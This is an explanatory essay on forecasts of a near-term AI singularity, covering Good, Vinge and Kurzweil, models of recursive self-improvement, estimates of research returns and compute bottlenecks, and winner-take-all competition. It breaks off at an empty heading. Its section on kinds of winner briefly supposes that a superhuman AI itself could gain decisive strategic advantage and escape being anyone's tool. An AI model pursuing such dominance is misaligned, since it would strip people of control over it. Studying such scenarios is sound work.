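# Forecasts of a near-term technological singularity and winner-take-all competition in AI

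## What is being forecast, and what would "winner-take-all" mean?

A technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast that past experience no longer helps predict the future. For decades, mostly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers used the term. In 2026 the heads of several large AI companies began to apply it to the present. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk wrote on 22 July, "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker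 Nvidia, dismissed the talk as "made up". The term was still being discussed in late November, when Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gathered the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers.

The executives probably did not all mean the same thing. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis was describing a dress rehearsal. Altman had written in 2025 of a "larval version" of AI improving itself, and had said he did not mean a system rewriting its own code unaided. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". He tried several definitions (technology beyond human control, people merging with machines, a future nobody can foresee, a machine far beyond any person) and concluded that none of them yet fits the world. One can accept his complaint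 without accepting his conclusion, since nobody can check a forecast before settling what event it is about.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest source is a single sentence in Ulam's (1958) obituary of a fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology was advancing ever faster, apparently towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, rather than simply growing to infinity. Ulam's sentence doesn't make clear whether either man meant the phrase technically. If so, it fits an unpredictable future better than an infinitely productive one.

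In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

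When Good writes "unquestionably," he makes an unstated assumption about speed. His argument establishes that a loop of machines designing better machines could exist, but if each new design took twice as long as the one before, improvement would continue forever without an explosion. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly the problems get harder compared with how quickly the designers get better.

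In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used von Neumann's word "singularity" for the change that a machine like Good's would bring. He defined it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", caused by intelligence greater than human. He considered such intelligence essential, because without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. AI was one of four routes he listed, alongside computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the brain. Extrapolating largely from progress in hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "within thirty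 years" for the past thirty years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea and changed it. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period in which change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. People take part by merging with their technology. Kurzweil argued that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* gave his date as around 2045. Kurzweil also presented Ulam's sentence as a quotation from von Neumann and interpreted it as describing exponential growth, but Ulam was summarising a conversation and mentioned acceleration without saying what kind.

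### Three claims under one word

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts the terms in causal order. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The process is the intelligence explosion, which writers now usually understand as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The end state is the singularity. This ordering makes the singularity sound like a single thing, but the word covers at least three claims that need not all be true together: that AI improves itself ever faster, that some growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and that the world becomes too changed to predict.

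AI could improve itself ever faster without any measure of its progress becoming infinite, and ordinary life could remain fairly easy to understand. Axios noted that even if AI advanced explosively inside the laboratories, the effects might take far longer to reach everyone else, because companies have to redesign their work and governments have to build expertise. Self-improvement does not necessarily accelerate. Zhang and colleagues review systems in which a language model criticises and revises its own output, and find that the gains typically level off after a few rounds.

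A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date doesn't require AI. On paper, a population would follow one if more people meant more inventors, and more inventors meant faster population growth. While it holds, such a curve gives an unusually exact forecast, so it doesn't make the future opaque.

The world could also become unpredictable without self-improving AI or infinite growth. The conversation Ulam reported was about technology in general, and one of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence is purely biological. Vinge's favourite comparison is the gap between humans and other animals. A single jump in intelligence could create a similar gap, even if progress was steady afterwards.

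Superhuman minds may not make prediction impossible. Kurzweil thought people could still make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. A contributor to an online debate on Vinge's essay, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, argued that even if we were like ants to such minds, we could still draw simple conclusions about what they would do. People might not notice when they cross into the singularity. The Week cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison with someone falling into a black hole, who passes the point of no return while everything looks the same as before.

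### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles in a constant time, though people often use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast". Kurzweil illustrates the exact meaning with lily pads that double every few days. When they cover less than one per cent of a lake, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, each taking the same time, they cover the whole lake.

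Growth is faster than exponential when doubling times get shorter, and how they shorten matters a great deal. The table shows three quantities that each start at 1 and take twelve months to double for the first time. Each entry is the number of months a quantity takes to reach the size on the left.

| Size reached | Exponential (doublings take 12, 12, 12, 12 … months) | Faster than exponential (12, 6, 4, 3 … months) | Finite-time (12, 6, 3, 1.5 … months) |
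|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 22 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 35.1 | 23.98 |
| about 1 million | 240 | 43.2 | just under 24 |
| infinity | never | never | 24 |

In the middle column, the doubling times shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Those times add up to exactly 24 months, so the quantity would double infinitely many times before then.

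The columns differ in how the proportional growth rate (growth per month divided by current size) responds to size. For an exponential, the rate is constant. In the middle column, it rises with the number of doublings so far, that is, with the logarithm of size. In the right-hand column, it rises in proportion to size, and the solution is x = 24/(24 − t), where x is size and t is time in months. This is the same kind of curve as y = 1/x, which Kurzweil uses to explain the mathematical meaning of a singularity.

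The same result follows if the growth rate rises as any positive power of size, however small. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. With a power of 0.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the previous one, and if the first takes twelve months, the curve reaches infinity after roughly fifteen years. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the model must fail by that date, and the practical question is how far the quantity climbs before it does.

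The middle and right-hand columns are also identical for the first two doublings and only a month apart after the third. A short record of accelerating progress is therefore not enough to tell which of the two curves it follows, even though they end very differently.

Kurzweil writes that growth rates will "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and that the curve will only look vertical, so his singularity is not of the finite-time kind. But any exponential looks vertical if one draws enough of it on one chart, and no point on it is special, so a date for the singularity has to come from something other than the curve's shape. Vinge spoke of an "exponential runaway", but he described successors arriving on ever shorter time scales, which is faster than exponential. Amodei's "AI exponential", taken literally, would belong in the most modest column of the table.

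### The events that carry dates

Because the singularity is so hard to pin down, careful forecasters date something narrower. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** A company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.
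- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

These milestones may be far apart. An Automated Coder might write nearly all of a laboratory's software while people still decide which experiments are worth running. A SAR would make those decisions too, but it could be superhuman at AI research and mediocre at law or medicine. Someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2030 therefore expects much slower progress than someone who expects TED-AI in 2030.

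Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar milestone and also the vaguest. It usually means a system with human-level ability in any discipline, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* treats it as the likely trigger of a singularity. Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. Live Science cites a 2025 analysis of more than 8,000 predictions, in which some forecasters put the chance of human-level AGI at about 50 per cent within a few decades. Some of the gap between these views must come from disagreement about what counts as AGI.

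The older forecasts have the same problem. Kurzweil's date for human-level machine intelligence, around 2029, is close to the end of Vinge's window in 2030, but Vinge was forecasting greater-than-human intelligence, with the human era ending shortly afterwards. Kurzweil expected the singularity about sixteen years after machines reached human level.

### Two kinds of winner

A contest is winner-take-all when the first or best competitor gets nearly all the reward, however small its margin. For example, a sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second gets the gold medal, whereas a baker whose bread is one per cent better than a rival's does not get all the town's customers.

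People who say that AI is winner-take-all may mean one of two things. In the commercial sense, one seller's models or services earn nearly all the revenue, and its rivals shrink into niches or close. In the strategic sense, one actor comes to dominate all others, including states, a position known as a decisive strategic advantage. That actor might be a company, a government, an alliance or even the AI itself, since Vinge doubted that a superhuman machine would remain anyone's tool.

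Commercial dominance does not guarantee strategic dominance, nor does strategic dominance guarantee commercial dominance. A company with 90% of all AI sales would still have to obey courts, regulators and the state that controls its electricity supply. A government could in principle gain overwhelming military power from an AI system it never sells, while a dozen firms compete for ordinary customers. Evidence about market shares is therefore directly relevant to commercial dominance but only weakly relevant to strategic dominance.

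A sudden singularity and a single winner are often forecast together because acceleration can turn a small lead into a large one. If two developers follow the same curve three months apart, and capability doubles every twelve months, the leader is always about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. On the finite-time curve in the table, the leader is 1.25 times as capable in month 12 and four times as capable in month 23, so a delay that once hardly mattered could become decisive. But this assumes that the follower cannot copy, buy or steal the leader's advances, and that the leader can turn greater capability into sales or power before the follower catches up. Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, treats "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions" as a separate question, namely whether the acceleration would happen inside one project or across many at once. A single winner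 could also emerge without any explosion, for instance if the largest seller of a steadily improving technology always had the lowest costs. Developers could also race to be first without expecting the winner to take everything. Vinge thought that laws against advanced automation would merely ensure that somebody else got it first, and that argument requires only that each advance give its owner a compelling advantage.

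## Can AI research feed on itself fast enough to run away?

Good's 1965 argument did not address speed. Machines could keep designing better machines forever without causing an intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to fill that gap with data in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They asked what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research and development (R&D) while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Sceptics often expect a slow transition because new chips take years to design and manufacture. That reason would no longer hold if better algorithms, data and code could drive an intelligence explosion on their own.

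A year and a half later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) took up this software-driven version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson also signed, so it is not an independent check on the earlier paper.

### The argument, step by step

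The argument starts from the progress human researchers already make. Developers improve AI by using more computing power or by improving the software, which here means everything except the chips. Part of the software progress can be measured by how much computing power it takes to match earlier performance. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so training efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the doubling time at about eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of given ability halved even faster, about every 3.6 months, though cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for some of that. Forethought settled on a doubling time of roughly six months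 for software efficiency, both in training systems and in running them.

Training a frontier system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and would reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues reach a similar figure by another method. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily supply by the tokens per working day gives 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of human researchers.

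That division assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but the first such systems may cost far more. Forethought concedes that they might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. But if efficiency kept doubling every six months, the computation needed would fall by three-quarters each year.

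Forethought roughly estimates that with so much extra labour, software efficiency would double every month or two. That would be a single jump in pace, and it would become an explosion only if the pace kept rising. Each gain in efficiency lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up progress, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next gain takes more work.

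### The condition for a runaway

The balance between the two forces depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling efficiency once more took as much work as has ever been done on AI software, r would be 1. If the same amount of work doubled efficiency twice, r would be 2.

Let K be cumulative research effort and A software efficiency, and set both to 1 on the day AI takes over the research. By the definition of r, A = K^r. With a fixed stock of chips, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so the new effort per month is proportional to A:

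dK/dt = cA = cK^r, where c is a constant.

One can compare the doubling times without solving this equation. Each doubling of A requires multiplying K by 2^(1/r). The second doubling starts from a K that is 2^(1/r) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the first. But the workforce is twice as large at every corresponding point, so the second doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the first. The same ratio holds for every later pair of consecutive doublings.

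When r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, though efficiency in the model still rises without limit. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also puts the dividing line at r = 1.

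The table works this out for a first doubling of six months. All times are in months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings | Time to grow 1,024-fold | Time to grow about a million-fold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3.0 | 19.8 | just under 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 37.7 | 49.5 | 55.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 60 | 120 | never |
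| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 321 | about 6,600 | never |

A value of r below 1 rules out a runaway but still allows a large burst of progress. At r = 0.7, a thousandfold gain takes 27 years and a millionfold gain more than five centuries, so the threshold matters a great deal over the long run, but it matters less at the start. All the times in a row shrink in proportion to the first doubling. If a huge AI workforce cut the first doubling to one month, the limit at r = 1.2 would be about nine months away. At r = 0.7, the same workforce would raise efficiency 64-fold in about 14 months before the pace dropped back to one doubling every six months. Human researchers at today's pace would need three years for the same gain.

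r cannot stay above 1 indefinitely, because a fixed stock of chips can only do so much. At the physical limit, r would be zero. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability, since people are merely the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. The size of an explosion would then depend on the distance to the limit, which cannot be worked out from r alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden therefore make that distance a separate input to their model, along with the initial jump in pace and the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.

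### Estimates of r

No company has handed all its research to AI, so nobody can yet measure r under those conditions. Researchers instead estimate it by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Forethought gives a rough example that covers algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the typical class of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though Forethought warns readers not to rely on this figure.

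For AI software, Forethought's best guess is between 1 and 4, which includes generous allowances for two effects. Better training methods multiply the gains from later improvements, such as fine-tuning a trained model or giving it tools, which might double the estimate. New abilities that no efficiency measure captures might double it again. Forethought then cuts the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast and researchers could run ever larger experiments. The allowances and the cut are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range extends from progress clearly fizzling out to the fastest row in the table.

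Ho and Whitfill tried to do this more formally for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models as a stand-in for research effort, and fitted a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The whole 90 per cent interval lies above 1 only for language models.

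Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not depend on papers. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. By that measure, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold. Efficiency therefore doubled slightly less often than research input, so r is just below 1.

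| Estimate | Basis | r |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, chips growing as in the past | Several fields, plus allowances made by judgement | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, chips fixed | The same, reduced by judgement | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Published papers | about 1.9 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Ho and Whitfill, the other two fields | Published papers | 1.2 or more (0.73 to 2.09 in one field, 0.38 to 2.71 in the other) |
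| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and spending on computing power | about 0.96 |
| Ho and Whitfill, all three fields, chips fixed | Published papers, with two-thirds of the weight on computing power | about 0.4 to 0.6 |

The last row shows how much r depends on chips. If new researchers are less useful without new chips to experiment on, r shrinks, to a third on Ho and Whitfill's weights. This is one simple way to account for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) study the shortage itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

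Ho and Whitfill have limited confidence in their own data. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from others, such as residual connections, which many language models use and which owe much to computer vision. A wider count that included academic research would probably show slower growth in effort, and so a higher r. For output, they had only an average rate of efficiency gain over several years, so they had to assume steady progress. Chan and colleagues give a reason to suspect that the estimates of r are too high. Some inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help mainly in very large training runs, so growth in computing power may have produced some of the progress that these estimates attribute to software.

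The model behind r also leaves out gains in intelligence, which are part of what people fear. It assumes that better software means more AI researchers of the same quality. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. Smarter researchers might contribute far more than extra ones, which would raise the effective r, but intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of messy historical data will not settle the matter. They propose experiments, such as giving groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group invents.

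I read this evidence as placing r somewhere near 1, without showing on which side.

### How sure Chan and colleagues are

Chan and colleagues conclude, based on Ho and Whitfill's counts of papers, that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but they warn that the data are few and the models stylised. Their evidence on other obstacles is thinner. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. Training data could run short in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow and costly, but AI agents can test changes to AI software quickly and learn from the results. Some tasks may resist automation, and here they cite a theoretical model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes the bottleneck. They say that nobody has measured which tasks would resist automation. They have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training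 runs, which can take three months or more.

They also point to the growing share of research work that AI systems already do, but judge that the resulting productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion. They conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion fits the existing evidence. This is a claim about what is possible, and they don't estimate how likely it is. Forethought had gone a little further in 2025, calling an explosion "at least decently likely" if AI automated all the research and nobody intervened.

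Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

The 76 per cent comes from a more general equation than the one above:

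dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here E is the current research workforce, λ describes how much faster progress gets when the workforce grows, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. The simple formula is the special case where λ is 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give an r of about 1.39.

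A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. Economists normally assume a λ of 1 or less, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call a value above 1 unrealistic, and hope only that the ratio of λ to β is sound. With the same r of 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. So even someone who accepts that r is above 1 has little reason to accept the 17-month estimate.

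### Ord's reply: feedback takes time

All these equations treat feedback as continuous, so that any small improvement in software immediately makes the whole workforce slightly larger. Toby Ord of Oxford University objects to this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps in AI research can last months or years, because somebody has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time.

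For each generation, his model includes the system's capability and the time it took to produce. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, say a day, only a finite number can be completed by any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total is still finite, however steeply the gains grow from one generation to the next.

Infinite capability at a finite date therefore requires infinitely many generations before that date. Ord proves that such a singularity occurs if and only if generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and capability grows without bound over the generations. Times that halve with each generation shrink fast enough, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not. No amount of improvement per generation can produce a singularity unless the sum is finite, in which case even adding the same small amount of capability each generation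 is enough.

The next table shows the effect on the r = 2 row of the earlier table. With r = 2 and continuous feedback, A grows at a rate proportional to A^1.5. (Ord uses r for this exponent, so his r would be 1.5 here.) In the last column, the same rule applies, but a better system joins the research only once every three months, about the length of a long training run. Each entry gives software efficiency as a multiple of its starting value.

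| Month | Steady six-month doublings | r = 2, continuous feedback | r = 2, a new generation every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 18 | 8 | 68 | 9 |
| 24 | 16 | infinite since month 20.5 | 37 |
| 30 | 32 | – | 412 |
| 36 | 64 | – | about 48,000 |

The steps remove the singularity and make the acceleration almost impossible to see for the first year and a half. Even so, by the end of the third year, growth is far ahead of the steady exponential. Ord wants to draw attention to this class of growth, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

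In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time is rare. It appears if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability, as in the middle column of the table comparing three shapes of growth. That could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the research community grew. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this version because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. When feedback takes time, this growth doesn't require such a special assumption. It occurs in any loop whose gains grow more than proportionally with capability and whose generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

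Forethought had considered training time and thought it would delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, they could use part of the gain to make runs a third as long and the rest to train systems effectively ten times as large. As long as each run was somewhat shorter than the last, run times could eventually approach zero. Shortening each run by a fixed proportion would satisfy Ord's condition. If the first run took two months and each later run took two-thirds as long as the one before, all the runs together would take six months. But after twenty such cuts, training a frontier system would take about 26 minutes, and every later run would have to be even shorter.

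Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already quick. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of gains from better tools if the model itself stayed the same. Improving the main phase of training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Forethought's answer depends on replacing the slow loops or repeatedly speeding them up, and neither side has measurements showing how far this could go.

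### What remains of the claim of suddenness

If Ord is right, a finite-time singularity poorly describes self-improving AI, and the limits of 20 and 55 months in the first table cannot be used as dates. He adds that people who use these models usually expect the curve to fit only for a while, though perhaps across a very large range of capability.

In the course Ord considers more likely, human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. It then levels off as the software approaches some limit. That limit might be the best that neural networks or the available data allow, rather than the highest intelligence possible.

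The machine-speed exponential could still be very fast. If each generation doubled efficiency and the floor were one month, efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with fourfold at Forethought's present rate. Ord gives an even milder example. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, society would face a decade of progress every year. Ord's theorem does not rule out a large and lasting speed-up, which is all that an intelligence explosion requires if the term means years of AI progress within months.

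The theorem makes an explosion harder to recognise in advance. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability, so an r above 1 over a few years of data is only weak evidence of what comes next. The choice of measure can also mislead. If the average time an AI system works between mistakes rises to infinity, its success rate has only reached 100 per cent on the tasks measured, and it may still be unable to do others. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main phase of training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

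## What could slow or stop the feedback?

A minimum generation time would keep AI progress finite but still allow a very large speed-up. Other obstacles might keep the speed-up small or end it early. AI research needs computing power, data and reliable feedback as well as researchers, and a company that suddenly gained millions of AI researchers would not gain more of these other inputs. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, review the obstacles between human-level AI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. They name something that might counteract each obstacle, but find it hard to say which obstacles would hold progress back for years and which would merely slow it.

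### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research can rarely tell from theory alone whether a new method will work, so they have to test it, and tests use chips. Chips are also needed to run these systems and train their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of chips for any of these three uses as a possible bottleneck. If the stock of chips is fixed, using more for one purpose leaves fewer for the other two.

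How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Extra researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the failures early. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per employee. The usual formula assumes that σ is the same for every mix of the two:

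F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is computing power for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal and K stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and the formula simplifies to F = 2L/(L+1). Raising L from 1 to 10 then multiplies output by 20/11, or about 1.8, and no amount of labour can more than double it. If σ is 1, output is the square root of L, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output, and output can keep growing without limit as labour increases.

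| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, adding labour alone can raise output only up to a ceiling, which depends on σ and on the weights given to labour and computing power. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour would raise output by only 50%.

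Economists have estimated σ for labour and physical capital in other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites 0.7 for American manufacturing and a general range equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87. If AI research were like manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed it up only about fivefold.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. The industrial estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies learn to reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful.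 Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days.

One reply to the concern that a fixed supply of chips would limit research is that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that better software doesn't increase the number of those, because developers also use the gains to make the largest runs more ambitious. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer experiments near that size, but algorithms kept improving.

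This evidence against a strict need for large experiments is weaker than it looks, because the average rates of software progress that Ho and Whitfill used cannot show whether progress slowed along the way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. Researchers working only with small models might have missed their value.

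Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because it thinks a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible. It bases that judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better software) by at least 100,000 in under a year. It expects the bottleneck to make little difference while AI labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution. By its own formula, though, the speed-ups at the two ends of its range for σ differ threefold at a thousand times the labour.

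### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, σ is high. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing power.

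They then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computing power became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as expected if it can replace staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive. On this measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

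Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had almost no direct data on computing power for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which partly explains the close fit they report. The first estimate uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that controlling for training compute changed the result, which should not have happened if the model were right.

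Which estimate is closer matters a great deal. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas instead get harder to find at the average rate in Ho and Whitfill's results, research at the ceiling would add about the same absolute amount of efficiency every month, so each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

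This is why Ho and Whitfill want experiments. Besides giving researchers random computing budgets, they suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, computing power is a weaker bottleneck. A third set of experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much each contributes to progress. But few organisations have enough chips to run tests at frontier scale. It would be cheaper to check whether advances come mostly from the laboratories with the most chips or repeatedly from the same few people.

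### Ideas that get harder to find

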